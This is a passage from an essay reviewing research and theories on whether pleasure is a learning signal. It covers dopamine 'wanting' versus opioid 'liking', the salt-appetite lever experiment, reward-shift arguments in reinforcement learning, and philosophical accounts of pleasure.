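Because of the daily doses, these mice had dopamine for part of the experiment, and it might have helped them keep or use what they had learned. But it was missing when they found the food, which is when a reward prediction error should have occurred. Together with the experiments using light, this suggests that dopamine can drive learning, but an animal can learn where food is without it.

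Researchers have had more success increasing "liking" with opioids, a family of chemicals that the brain makes and that morphine imitates. When they inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug into one part of a rat's nucleus accumbens, the rat shows at least twice as many positive reactions to sugar. This "hedonic hotspot" has a volume of about one cubic millimetre, a tenth of the whole accumbens. If hotspots scale with the size of the brain, a human one would be about a cubic centimetre. A "coldspot" lies further back in the accumbens, where the same drug halves the positive reactions but still makes the rat eat more.

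The table compares these results. Apart from the 1998 depletion study, the figures come from Berridge and Kringelbach's review.

| Change in the brain | Seeking or eating | "Liking" of a sweet taste |
|---|---|---|
| Current in the lateral hypothalamus | At least four times as much eating | No increase, sometimes disgust |
| Loss of about 99% of dopamine | Stops | Normal |
| Mutation that raises dopamine | Faster running to the reward | No increase |
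| Dopamine stimulation in the hotspot | More eating | No change |
| Opioid drug in the hotspot | More eating | At least doubled |
| Opioid drug in the coldspot | More eating | Halved |

The coldspot is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the view that animals pursue things only as far as they enjoy them, because the rat eats more of a food while showing half as much "liking" for sweetness.

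The ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, contains another hotspot. The two work together. Blocking opioid activity in either one stops an injection in the other from increasing "liking". But only the pallidal hotspot seems necessary for ordinary enjoyment. Rats with damage there react to sugar with intense disgust, while rats with damage to the accumbens react normally.

Most of this evidence comes from Berridge's laboratory or its collaborators, who have a stake in the theory. Palmiter's experiments on mice provide some independent support, but they measured preference for sweet water, which is less specific than facial reactions because it reflects both "wanting" and "liking".

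Cocaine is a problem for the theory because it raises dopamine and people enjoy it. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations. The first is that cocaine also leads the brain to release its own opioids, which could produce the pleasure. The second is that people may partly mistake intense "wanting" for pleasure, because everything around them suddenly seems attractive. Experimenters can test the first explanation by blocking opioids. The second is harder to test, because defenders of the theory could use it to reinterpret almost any conflicting report of pleasure.

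### A cue that changed its pull overnight

The experiments above separate "wanting" from "liking". *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) separates "wanting" from what an animal has learned about a cue's past value. The researchers taught rats that a cue predicted something disgusting, then changed the rats' bodies so that the disgusting thing would become good.

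The cue was a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time it appeared, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and ignored the third. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

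Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been salt-deficient and had never found such a salty taste pleasant. In the next test, the levers appeared without any solution.

The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never produced anything. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the deficiency had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

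The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. They showed about forty times as many positive reactions to it as before, and less than half as many signs of disgust. Tasting it did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, once the rats had recovered their normal salt levels, much of the attraction had disappeared, again without the rats retasting the 9% solution.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but the reversal was large and happened in essentially all of them. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. That would not explain why the rats went to the salt lever but continued to ignore the third lever.

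In this experiment, over 80% of the rats also made positive faces at the salt lever before they had tasted the salt in their new state. "Wanting" and "liking" changed together, so the experiment does not separate them.

### Why a stored value is not enough

Suppose the brain stores a single value for the lever and updates it by temporal-difference learning. If the salt is worth −1, the lever's value is close to −1 after fifty pairings. This value, like the cached value of a press in the devaluation test, cannot change until something new follows the lever. The rat should therefore back away when the lever first appears in the new state. With more experience of salt in that state, the value would gradually rise and become positive, but the rats did not need that experience.

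Letting deficiency turn up the strength of every stored value would not help. Tripling −1 gives −3, and the rat would retreat faster. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes instead that the body's state can shift the value. For a cue that comes just before the taste, and leaving out any later rewards, the rule that Robinson and Berridge use is

pull of the cue = r + log κ

Here r is the learned value of the taste and κ (kappa) represents the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1 and its natural logarithm is 0, so the pull is −1. If deficiency raises κ to 10, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the pull becomes +1.3.

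The formula gets the sign right, but it doesn't explain why the shift applied only to the salt lever. If deficiency added 2.3 to every cue, the rats would have started nibbling the third lever too. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have learned what each lever predicts, as well as how good or bad it had been. The salt lever brings saltiness to mind, and the brain works out what saltiness is worth in the body's present state. This model-based calculation explains why the salt lever became attractive at once while the appeal of the other levers stayed the same.

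It leaves unclear where the new value comes from. A model-based learner usually values an outcome by how good it was in the past, and these rats had only bad memories of such intense salt. In other experiments, rats with a new appetite for salt did not pursue actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. Cues therefore seem able to gain value in a way that remembered actions sometimes can't.

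Dayan and Berridge's simplest suggestion, which comes from Pavlov, is that a cue may partly activate the brain regions that respond to the outcome itself. If evolution has given rats circuits that make salt attractive whenever they are short of it, the lever could engage those circuits even if the rats have no memory of salt tasting good. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces a similar idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that bodily states change how attractive a learned cue is, much as hunger changes the taste of food.

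*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive term to reinforcement learning that measures how far the body is from its ideal state. Salt can then be rewarding only when the animal is short of it, which explains why the animal's response to the taste changes. But this explains the rat's first approach to the lever only if the rat has already stored the fact that the lever signals salt.

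These rats pose the same difficulty for the mechanism claim as Costa's rats, which checked the food port after a sound that had never led to food. No good outcome had strengthened a path from the salt lever to approach. The lever had brought only a disgusting outcome, and the rats had practised moving away from it. Costa's rats combined two learned facts, but these rats combined one learned fact with their bodies' current needs.

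The role of dopamine in this experiment is also less certain than the theory of "wanting" suggests. In separate rats, the lever and the deficiency together increased a marker of neural activity in the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, but this does not show that dopamine caused the approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, so animals may be able to "want" salt without dopamine in the accumbens.

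### How far the separation holds in people

Researchers cannot inject drugs into people's hotspots, so the human evidence comes mostly from illness and from drugs that affect the whole brain. Some of it fits the animal results well. People with Parkinson's disease lose much of their dopamine but give sweet tastes the same pleasantness ratings as other people do. Drugs that reduce dopamine's effects have lowered people's ratings of how much they want a drug such as cocaine without lowering their ratings of how good it feels. When amphetamine raises dopamine, the size of the increase correlates more strongly with how much people want the drug than with how much they like it.

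High doses of drugs that imitate dopamine can leave Parkinson's patients with compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby. Berridge and Kringelbach note that these patients typically do not describe intense pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of the loss of pleasure in illness, likewise concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change "liking" in animals or humans.

The strongest evidence against this separation comes from a study of music. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) had volunteers listen to music in separate sessions after taking the dopamine precursor levodopa, the dopamine blocker risperidone or a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure in the music and the amount they would pay for it, and risperidone reduced both. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* cites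 this as evidence that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure.

Brain imaging gives similar, though only correlational, evidence. *Biological principles for music and mental health* describes studies in which dopamine surged in the nucleus accumbens when music gave listeners chills, and in which the accumbens responded more strongly in people who liked the music more.

Defenders of the separation can reply that risperidone also blocks receptors for other brain chemicals, but that does not explain why levodopa had the opposite effect. They can also reply that people who are more drawn to a song may rate it as more enjoyable. That could be true, but it again treats a report of pleasure as a mistake. A better explanation may be that dopamine affects the pleasure of music directly, but not that of sugar. Much of the pleasure of a song comes from expecting what follows and finding the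 expectation met or broken, and dopamine is involved in prediction. This would also explain why levodopa increased pleasure in Ferreri's study but did not raise pleasure ratings in an earlier study that did not use music.

Opioids probably contribute to musical pleasure as well. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* cites recent evidence that they play a prominent part. It also links D1 dopamine receptors mainly with motivation and how vigorously people act, so music engaging these receptors does not by itself show that they produce the pleasure.

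Sebastian Korb and colleagues (2020) compared the dopamine and opioid systems by giving 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The rewards were food and gentle touch. Both blockers made people work less hard for food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions when they received a reward they liked. These results largely match what the animal research predicts, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

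The evidence that wanting and liking are separate in humans is therefore strongest for simple tastes, which people can enjoy normally with much less dopamine than usual. The evidence that opioids produce the feeling of pleasure in humans is weaker. For music, the best experiment so far suggests that dopamine affects enjoyment as well as desire.

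## Whether pleasure is a learning signal

Dopamine can help a rat learn about a cue without making sugar taste any better, so anyone who identifies pleasure with learning must identify it with some other part of the process. Pleasure might be the strengthening of synapses, the reward r that goes into the calculation, or the prediction error δ that comes out of it. These candidates differ on the child's twentieth visit to the drawer, when she finds exactly the sweet she expected. The reward is as large as ever and she will probably still enjoy the sweet, but the error is zero, and if the error drives the strengthening, hardly any synapse changes.

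### Strengthening without pleasure

Animals also learn fear by strengthening synapses. When a shock follows a tone, connections that carry the tone to the amygdala, a region that helps produce fear, grow stronger, and the tone alone then makes the animal freeze. If strengthening were pleasure, the animal would feel pleasure as it learned to fear the tone. In the striatum, bad outcomes can also strengthen synapses and good ones can weaken them, so neither strengthening nor weakening has a fixed valence.

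A defender of the view that pleasure is a learning signal could count only the changes that make the preceding action more likely, whether synapses strengthen or weaken. This excludes fear, but it has trouble explaining why a child still enjoys the twentieth sweet from a drawer. Pleasure does fade with repetition, as Hebb noticed with detective stories, but the child enjoys the sweets long after there is nothing left to learn about the drawer.

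### Pleasure as the reward number

Brian Tomasik of Reducing Suffering places pleasure earlier in the process. His best guess is that it consists of the brain broadcasting the news of a reward r and the many after-effects of that broadcast. Learning is only one of these effects, because the broadcast also reaches systems for planning, speech, movement and hormones. That would explain why people with Parkinson's disease, who learn less well from reward, can still enjoy things. Tomasik conjectures that their networks for computing r stay mostly intact.

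This version can account for the expected sweet, since r does not depend on what the child predicted. The value of r can also depend on the state of her body, so it should shrink after she has eaten ten sweets. Similarly, Tomasik cites a 1976 report of a brain cell that responded to the taste of glucose only when the animal was hungry.

It also assigns fear and pain to different terms in the equation. Suppose a dental patient learns that she will get the rougher of two assistants. Nothing has hurt yet, so r is 0, but the value she predicts has dropped. Tomasik suggests that this drop is roughly fear, whereas pain comes with r.

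It is harder to explain why one number in a brain or program should count as pleasure and another should not. A network that turns a taste into r looks much like any other network with a single output. Tomasik answers that the difference lies in the output's effects, and he doubts that an image classifier has anything like valence. This is reasonable, but it makes pleasure a suite of reactions to r rather than r itself. An animal with fixed behaviour could have most of those reactions without learning anything.

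### Adding a constant to every reward

Tomasik describes a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving box. It receives 0 while the pole is nearly upright and the box is near the centre, −1 in most other positions, and −1,000 when the pole falls. If the reward r were simply pleasure or pain, this program would never have a pleasant moment. If 1,000 were added to every reward, the program would receive 1,000, 999 or 0, and would never have an unpleasant moment.

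Suppose someone puts the pole back up whenever it falls, so that the task never ends. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the discounted return, G, as follows:

G′ = (r₁ + c) + γ(r₂ + c) + γ²(r₃ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

The extra amount is the same whatever the program does. With c = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, every state gains 10,000 in value under every policy. A policy that was worth 3 more than another is still worth 3 more, so the best policy stays the best. Once the program's predictions have adjusted to the new rewards, its prediction errors are the same as well:

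δ′ = (r + c) + γ[V(s′) + c/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + c/(1 − γ)] = δ

The terms in c cancel because c + γc/(1 − γ) equals c/(1 − γ). Two programs could therefore balance their poles in exactly the same way, with the same errors, even if one never received a positive reward and the other never received a negative one. So the sign of the reward cannot by itself determine whether a state is pleasant.

The proof fails if the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. An agent that keeps going for n steps collects an extra c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. Tomasik imagines a rabbit for which a day of eating grass is worth 1 and being eaten by a fox is worth −10,000. If a fox is bound to catch it eventually and there is no discounting, one more day of grass improves the rabbit's total from −10,000 to −9,999. If 2 is subtracted from every reward, grass is worth −1 and the fox −10,002, so one more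 day lowers the total from −10,002 to −10,003. The rabbit then maximizes its total reward by being eaten as soon as possible.

A defender of the reward version could fix the zero point by considering an agent that can die. For such an agent, a positive reward is one that makes an extra step better than stopping. The sign of the reward then affects behaviour, but zero may not be the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant. Someone with a mild headache would usually choose another hour of life over none, even though the headache is unpleasant.

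The defender can also point to early learning. If an agent's predictions all start at 0 and its rewards are negative, each action turns out worse than predicted, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. If its rewards are positive, it may settle for the first action that works. Adding a constant to every reward therefore affects how the agent explores, even when it doesn't affect the best policy. But this effect depends on how the reward compares with the starting prediction, so the defender is now relying on the sign of the prediction error rather than the sign of the reward.

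Tomasik is not troubled by the shift, because he thinks happiness is a collection of responses rather than the sign of a number. In animals, some receptors respond only to damage and others only to sweetness, so there is a natural gap between pain and pleasure. This seems to be the best reply for animals with such receptors. For something as simple as the pole-balancer, he thinks there may be no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a tree stump is a chair or a table.

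### Happiness as prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted a measure of happiness whose sign would not change when someone added a constant to every reward or multiplied every reward by a positive number. The temporal-difference error, δ, has this property once the agent's predictions have adjusted, so they defined the agent's happiness as δ. They left open whether the agent feels this happiness.

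They split the error into two parts. The payout is the difference between the reward and what the agent expected, and the good news is the change in the agent's prediction of the future. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight just before the crew announces that the engines have failed. The payout is slightly positive, but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy overall. Rising rewards can come with unhappiness for the same reason. Alice, in a drug trial, feels more pleasure with each injection, and she infers from this that she is getting the real drug and will suffer for it later.

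A fully expected meal still pleases us although δ is zero. This is a serious objection to equating δ with pleasure, but it doesn't apply to Daswani and Leike's definition, which equates pleasure with reward and happiness with δ. By that definition, the diner has pleasure without any gain in happiness. The definition has a different problem, because the constant that led Daswani and Leike to reject reward as a measure of happiness makes the sign of their "pleasure" just as arbitrary.

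Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness also has consequences that are hard to accept. An agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is. They compare this with studies of lottery winners and accident victims, in which people mostly returned to their earlier level of happiness. But those levels differ from person to person, which the definition doesn't explain. In another version of the story, Mary is convinced from the start that the plane will crash. The announcement hardly changes what she expects, so the free drink leaves her happy.

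An agent could even guarantee its own happiness by always predicting less than the worst possible future. If the lowest reward is −1 and γ is 0.9, the worst possible future is worth −10, so the agent would fix every prediction below that. Every step would then bring a positive error, but the agent would no longer act sensibly because its predictions would not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

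### Whether a signed signal has to be felt

*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) makes the stronger claim that valence is goal-relative prediction error. On this view, feeling is what the process of optimization is like from the inside.

Berg starts from the premise that a learner must have goals, try actions, compare the outcomes with the goals and change its behaviour accordingly. The comparison must have a sign, because an error of 0.3 with no sign does not show which way to change. Felt valence is also positive or negative, comes in degrees and depends on goals. Berg argues that when two things have the same structure and the same causal role, and no observation separates them, the best explanation is that they are one thing, like heat and molecular motion.

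He also thinks nobody can coherently describe the alternative. If a system registers an outcome as bad for its goal, represents it as a move away from what it wants, and learns to avoid it, then in his view we have already described a system with negative valence, and adding "but it feels nothing" contradicts that description.

The sign of the gradient that trains a neural network determines whether to raise or lower a weight, not whether the result was good or bad, though Berg treats the gradient as a signed evaluation. Suppose a program has a single weight w that should be 1, and its loss, the measure of its error, is (w − 1)². When w is 0.5, the gradient is −1 and the program raises the weight; when w is 1.5, the gradient is +1 and the program lowers it. The loss is 0.25 in both cases, so the two mistakes are equally bad even though the gradients have opposite signs.

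Berg infers that if his theory is right, training by loss minimization would be a predominantly negative experience. The shift problem applies here too, because subtracting 10 from the loss makes it negative throughout the useful range without changing any gradient.

The temporal-difference error is a better candidate, since its sign separates better than expected from worse. But a signed signal can change behaviour without seeming good or bad to the animal. The dopamine signal for actions in the tail of the striatum strengthened the mice's choices, yet they neither sought nor avoided a place where light triggered it. Berg could answer that this signal does not compare anything with a goal, but then the argument would depend mainly on goals, and the sign alone would not be enough.

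Berg's treatment of thermostats raises a similar difficulty. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the sign of the difference, but Berg says it has no experience because it does not learn. So he accepts that a system can make an evaluation with a sign and feel nothing. He needs to explain why storing the result for next time would turn that evaluation into a feeling. The argument from the sign does not explain this, because the evaluation has a sign whether or not the system learns from it.

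Berg also says that an agent that fully expects a large penalty still feels bad when it comes. This is plausible, but δ is then zero. An agent that expected −10 and received −10 has nothing new to learn, even though it is 10 short of a goal of 0. The feeling must therefore depend on the distance from the goal and not on the error that the agent learns from. Berg cannot easily accept that, because he also holds that the feeling is the signal that drives learning.

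His strongest experimental example is a study of pain relief by Ulrike Bingel and colleagues. They kept the heat and the dose of an opioid drug the same and changed only what people expected. Positive expectations doubled the drug's benefit, and negative ones eliminated it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if feeling were a simple prediction error, because people who expected more relief from the same dose should then have been more disappointed. The result fits better with a theory in which feeling combines the expectation with the incoming signal than with one in which the expectation is subtracted.

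Berg responds that the experiments on "wanting" and "liking" separate two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. But he leaves open whether "liking" involves a comparison with a goal. That is a large concession, because the taste of sugar is one of the clearest examples of a pleasant experience.

The heat analogy is therefore premature. Physicists could show that molecular motion does what heat does, such as melting ice and expanding gases. Whether the error does what pleasure does is still disputed, and the expected meal appears to be a counterexample. To his credit, Berg proposes tests. He predicts that if researchers could find the signed evaluation inside an AI system and reverse it, the system's learning and its reports of good and bad experience would reverse together. But a language model learns to describe feelings from human writing, so its reports would be weak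 evidence that anything had felt good or bad to it.

### What people report while they learn

Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014) measured how happiness changes from one minute to the next. In a smartphone game, 18,420 people made 30 choices each between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three choices, the game asked how happy they were at that moment. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets out the model:

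Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials up to the current one. CR is a sure reward the player chose, EV is the average return of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the difference between the gamble's result and that average. The baseline w₀ is the player's usual mood. The forgetting factor γ makes older trials count for less, rather than discounting future rewards.

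In a similar laboratory experiment, the weights were 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.80 for prediction errors. Suppose a player can take 30 points or gamble on an equal chance of 0 or 72. Taking the sure points adds 0.52 × 30, or 15.6, to happiness, in units that are useful only for comparison. Choosing the gamble, which returns 36 points on average, adds 0.35 × 36, or 12.6. Winning then adds 28.8, and losing subtracts 28.8. A player who loses ends up at −16.2 without having lost any points, which could not happen if happiness were simply the sum of rewards.

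Later work has replicated the main result. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* reports a larger weight for prediction errors than for expected values in all four of its gambling datasets.

The link may depend partly on dopamine. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes another experiment by Rutledge's group, in which a drug that raised dopamine made prediction errors affect happiness more strongly.

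The positive weight on sure rewards may still reflect surprise, because the offer itself can be good news. The average trial was worth about 5.5 points, so a sure 30 was a pleasant surprise when it appeared on the screen. Daswani and Leike also tested their own definition on the smartphone data, after removing 762 people whose ratings never changed. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's model and 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. They called the result inconclusive. Players expected little on average, so rewards and prediction errors were almost equal.

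Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated learning from reward by varying the size of a reward independently of its probability. Happiness tracked errors about probability, which people needed to learn the task, and not variables irrelevant to learning. This is good evidence that mood is related to learning, but mood over several trials is not the same as the pleasure of eating one sweet.

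A newer study, *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), tested reward and prediction error together with counterfactual comparison, in which people feel better when the option they chose turns out better than the one they rejected. Participants repeatedly chose between two pictures, saw the payoffs of both and often rated how they felt.

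All three theories predict that more money feels better, so Parr and colleagues estimated the effect of each ingredient separately and looked for the mixture of theories that fitted the pattern. For example, if a dollar received raises a rating by 3 and a dollar expected lowers it by 2, the effect is 3r − 2V. This equals r + 2(r − V), or one part reward and two parts prediction error. The table gives the share of the measured effects that each theory explained.

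| Theory | Study 1 (101 people) | Study 2 (191 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual comparison | 0.24 | 0.09 |

All three contributed in both studies, but in very different proportions. In the first study, people rated their general feeling. In the second, they rated how a particular choice or outcome made them feel, wording that Parr and colleagues had expected to draw attention to the reward. The payments also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole change. Still, the pattern resembles Daswani and Leike's distinction between pleasure and happiness, since ratings of an outcome mostly reflect its reward, while ratings of general feeling reflect how things are going compared with expectations.

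The ordinary prediction error does not include the payment from the other picture, so a theory that equates feeling with that error cannot easily explain the counterfactual share. A broader learning signal might do better. Bennett, Davidson and Niv propose that mood is a slowly fading sum of the advantages of one's actions. An action's advantage is how much better it was than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a choice pays $5 and the alternative would have lost $5. If a person makes this choice 80% of the time, her average is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or $3, and the advantage is $2. If she makes it only 20% of the time, her average is −$3 and the advantage is $8. The same win should therefore please her more when she was less likely to choose it.

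Parr and colleagues then asked whether feelings affect learning in turn. In a third study, 421 people chose between pictures that could each pay 5 cents, pay nothing or lose 5 cents, with the same odds for every picture. Before each choice, a box showed a gain or loss of $2, which had a 50% chance of replacing the picture's payment. People who had hoped to win the $2 felt worse about getting 5 cents, although the 5 cents were worth the same.

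People came to prefer pictures that had paid more and those whose results had felt better. In this study the estimated effect of past feelings was 0.51, against 0.29 for past payments. The first two studies had found a larger effect for payments, but their designs favoured that result. The researchers estimated the feelings with a model and did not control them directly, so the findings do not prove that feelings cause the preferences, but they are consistent with the view that pleasure is one of the things people learn from, not the learning itself.

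### Pleasure as an input to learning

A sweet benefits the child's body through its nutrients, but her gut takes a long time to measure them, and by then she has done many other things. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that "liking" is an early estimate of what the gut will measure. The taste lets her learn at once, and later evidence can correct the estimate.

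His proposal uses a technique called potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A programmer gives each state a potential, Φ (phi), which is a rough guess at its long-run worth. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

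[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every guess after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these guesses cancel. The total of the hints depends only on where the agent started, which it cannot change, so the hints speed up learning without changing the best policy. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ is −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

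Dayan leaves out discounting, so his hint is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a sweet taste raises Φ from 0 to 1, and Φ returns to 0 when digestion is over. If the food contains nutrients worth 1, an animal eating it for the first time has an error of +1 at the taste and 1 − 1 = 0 at digestion. If the food contains only artificial sweetener, the error at digestion is −1, which cancels the +1 that "liking" produced at the taste.

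In a simulation, a very sweet food without nutrients quickly became attractive and then lost its appeal entirely. A nutritious food with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended up with the most. A food whose sweetness matched its nutrients quickly gained its proper value and kept it. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had done this experiment with animals, but he cites a finding that sucralose, a sweetener without nutrients, released as much dopamine in the ventral striatum as sugar did. This fits a teaching signal that responds to taste.

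This account explains how a child can like her twentieth sweet as much as ever and learn nothing from it. The taste still raises Φ by 1, but her learned prediction is now also 1, so the prediction error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The account is less convincing about digestion. If "liking" is the change in Φ, the fall in Φ at digestion should be as unpleasant as the taste was pleasant, but people don't usually feel that way an hour after lunch. Dayan could say that only the rise produces a feeling, but the mathematics does not require this.

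He also considers a version without any external reward. Evolution might have given animals a Φ that estimates something like their expected lifetime from the state of their bodies. Good events would then be those that raise the estimate. Without discounting, adding a constant to Φ everywhere makes no difference, so the natural zero in this version is no change in Φ.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms in connection with AI safety, also treats pleasure as something that trains motivation. He uses "valence" for motivational pull and "hedonic tone" for pleasure or displeasure. In his model, the brain learns to guess what valence a thought should have, and innate circuits produce hedonic tone. The thought's actual valence is a weighted average of the guess and the hedonic tone.

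When the tone has most of the weight, as during a massage, the brain treats it as the correct answer and adjusts its guess to match, so the idea of another massage will be appealing next week. When the guess has most of the weight, as when someone is working on a maths problem, the brain adjusts each guess towards the one after it, as in temporal-difference learning with no reward. The model also explains how people can do things they don't enjoy. Suppose someone is cold and thinks of going upstairs for a sweater. If the guess is +5, the tone is −2 and both have equal weight, the pull is +1.5, so she goes.

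People often object that friendship and discovery are pleasant, yet no gene could encode a friend's email. Byrnes replies that the innate circuits receive signals from parts of the brain that learn, so they can respond to thoughts as well as tastes. He accepts that the genome must be able to build such circuits, which is a strong constraint. He considers the model tentative, and gave perhaps a 30% chance that he would come to think it importantly wrong within a year or two.

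Both accounts connect pleasure closely with learning without treating them as the same thing. That seems the most defensible way to revise the claim that they are identical. Pleasure could help the brain learn, but the brain could also learn some things without it, just as the mice learned to find food without dopamine and the rats learned the order of unrewarded sounds.

### Values and commands

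If pleasure is an input to learning, it could be one that represents value, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that valence does. On his view, a pleasant taste represents the food as good for the animal to some degree, without needing words or concepts. The brain can then compare very different options on the same scale, so someone choosing between a swim and a film can imagine each and compare how good they seem.

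Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward argued in 2019 that a pleasant experience contains a command, roughly "More of me!", and an unpleasant one contains "Less of me!". The command is about the experience itself, not the food or action that caused it. In mice, the dopamine signal for actions works like an instruction to repeat a turn, but it doesn't seem to please them. The theory is consistent with this because the instruction is not about an experience, so the theory doesn't imply that it should feel good.

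The shift problem is also easy to solve on the command theory, because "more" and "less" have a natural boundary between them. Carruthers has to say what counts as zero value, perhaps something that neither helps nor harms the animal. But his theory better explains what goes wrong with artificial sweetener, which is that the pleasant taste falsely represents the drink as nourishing. A command can be unwise but not false, so Barlassina and Hayward need another explanation.

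Their command theory connects pleasure directly with motivation, which is harder to do if pleasure is a representation of value. Someone with depression may judge that a walk would be good for her but feel no pull to go. Carruthers can reply that she makes the judgement in words but lacks the feeling of value. The rats that ate more while showing less "liking" are harder for the command theory to explain. On this theory, the rats' experience of sweetness should have contained a weaker demand for more, so the extra eating must have come from something other than the pleasure.

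Recent experiments offer some support for Carruthers. Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, reports initial evidence from classical conditioning studies that people's feelings about a stimulus correspond to its value relative to some point of comparison, not to its reinforcing effects. But Barlassina and Hayward could accept this result and keep their theory, because a command to prolong an experience is different from a reinforcing effect, which changes later behaviour.

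## How many dimensions pleasure and motivation have

Carruthers's theory puts a swim and a film on one scale of goodness, and most of the other theories of pleasure discussed so far make a similar assumption. The reward r and the prediction error δ are single numbers, so each can only be higher or lower.

Pleasure and motivation could be one-dimensional in three senses, and each needs its own evidence. Pleasant experiences might share a single felt quality. Good and bad feeling might be opposite ends of one axis, so that more of one always means less of the other. The brain might also learn from a single teaching signal. The number of teaching signals would not show whether pleasures feel alike, since they could all feel alike in a brain with a dozen chemical teaching signals, or share nothing except their effect on learning in a brain with one.

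### What a warm bath and a solved proof have in common

A warm bath feels like heat on the skin and loosening muscles, while finishing a proof feels like confusion suddenly clearing. Someone who looks for a feeling common to both may well find none. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem, and it challenges the view that pleasure is one simple feeling present in varying amounts in everything we enjoy.

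The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked in his own experience for a feeling common to all pleasures and could not find one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that pleasant experiences are alike only in being desirable for the way they feel. Gilbert Ryle went further in 1949 and denied that pleasure is an episode of feeling. In his view, to enjoy gardening is to garden wholeheartedly and without distraction.

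Other philosophers say that the bather and the mathematician share an attitude. Fred Feldman holds that being pleased about something is an attitude like belief and requires no particular feeling. The bather is pleased that she is warm, and the mathematician is pleased that the proof works. This solves the heterogeneity problem because one attitude can have any number of objects.

The attitude view has more trouble explaining pleasure in newborn babies. A baby who licks her lips at sugar on her first day probably has few beliefs of any kind, and none about sugar that she could be pleased about. The Encyclopedia raises a similar objection to Bennett Helm's view that pleasures and pains depend on a larger pattern of concerns, such as concern for one's own body. Helm's view implies that a dying patient who no longer cares about his body and hopes to die quickly should not be in pain or need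 morphine.

Defenders of a shared feeling can reply that Sidgwick was looking for the wrong kind of thing. Roger Crisp compares enjoyment with colour. Red and blue are both colours, though they have no common ingredient. Shelly Kagan suggests comparing pleasantness with the volume of a sound. A whisper and a trumpet differ in volume, though nobody can hear volume on its own. If pleasantness is like volume, it could be a real dimension of experience even though a search for a separate ingredient would fail.

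The example of the child eating sweets supports this reply. Her eleventh sweet may taste as sweet as the first but be less pleasant, so something in her experience other than the taste seems to have changed. That may not be the same thing that changes when a bath goes on too long. Ivar Labukt's defence of felt pleasure allows for several pleasant feelings rather than one.

Introspection may also be a poor way to settle the matter. According to the Encyclopedia, demanding tasks reduce activity in brain networks that may keep track of how we feel, and looking hard for one's own pleasure is a demanding task. Sidgwick's failure to find a shared feeling is therefore weak evidence that none exists. For the same reason, we should not put much trust in people who say they find it easily.

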